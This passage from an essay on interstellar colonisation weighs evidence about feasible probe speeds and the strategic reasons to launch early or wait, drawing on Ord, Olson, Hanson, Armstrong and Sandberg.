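At f = 0.1, the probability of the slower speed falls from 99.9 to 88 per cent. With a perfect search, it returns to its starting value of 50 per cent. Olson and Ord leave open how many expanding civilisations existing surveys would have noticed, so we can't yet say how much the empty sky should change anyone's view.

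One proposed test of this assumption is Breakthrough Starshot, whose target speed is 0.2c. If the assumption is sound, that speed is close to the practical limit for any civilisation, and the project should run into frustrating, unforeseen difficulties. Starshot has been paused, but this barely tests the prediction because nobody had built the system. Experiments on dust impacts and high-speed sails would be better evidence about feasible speeds than finding another empty patch of sky.

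### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

Each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, "about one part in five billion" of what we could otherwise settle, according to Ord (2020) in *The precipice*. He argues that the relative loss is what matters, which makes this a weak reason to hurry. Even a thousand years of deliberation would lose only one part in five million. If a soft takeoff delayed the first launch by ten years compared with a hard one, we would lose about thirty galaxies out of billions.

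Competition with alien civilisations adds little reason to rush. If two civilisations expand towards each other at 0.9c and one delays its start by a century, their eventual border shifts by 45 light-years. On Hanson and colleagues' estimates, that border would be at least hundreds of millions of light-years away.

Human rivals are a better reason. Armstrong and Sandberg expect some groups to want to settle space for its own sake and others to want to escape a dominant power. That power might send probes everywhere first to stop them, even if it had no use for the galaxies. It might also fear that someone else would use the resources against it. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that claiming everything early is always the safest choice. This holds only if launching first doesn't provoke a conflict, which is doubtful while the rivals live in one solar system.

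Leaving first doesn't guarantee arriving first. If one group launches at 0.5c and another follows twenty years later at 0.9c, the second overtakes the first after 22.5 light-years. Groups that fear being overtaken will put more energy into speed, but going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes 3.5 times the energy and saves only nine years on a journey of 1,000 light-years.

Hanson argued in an earlier paper that such competition could become permanent. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, he expected colonies that spread in short hops to evolve towards rapid expansion, with no concern for leaving useful resources behind. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that direct launches need only a couple of generations, which leaves little time for such evolution and makes the project easier to control. Their reply works best if one authority plans the launches, because rival groups on Earth could waste resources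 in the first generation.

Another reason to wait is that a launch soon becomes impossible to undo, because a message cancelling the mission travels only slightly faster than the probe. To reach Proxima before the probe, the message would have to leave within six months of launch if the probe travels at 0.9c, or within 16 days at 0.99c.
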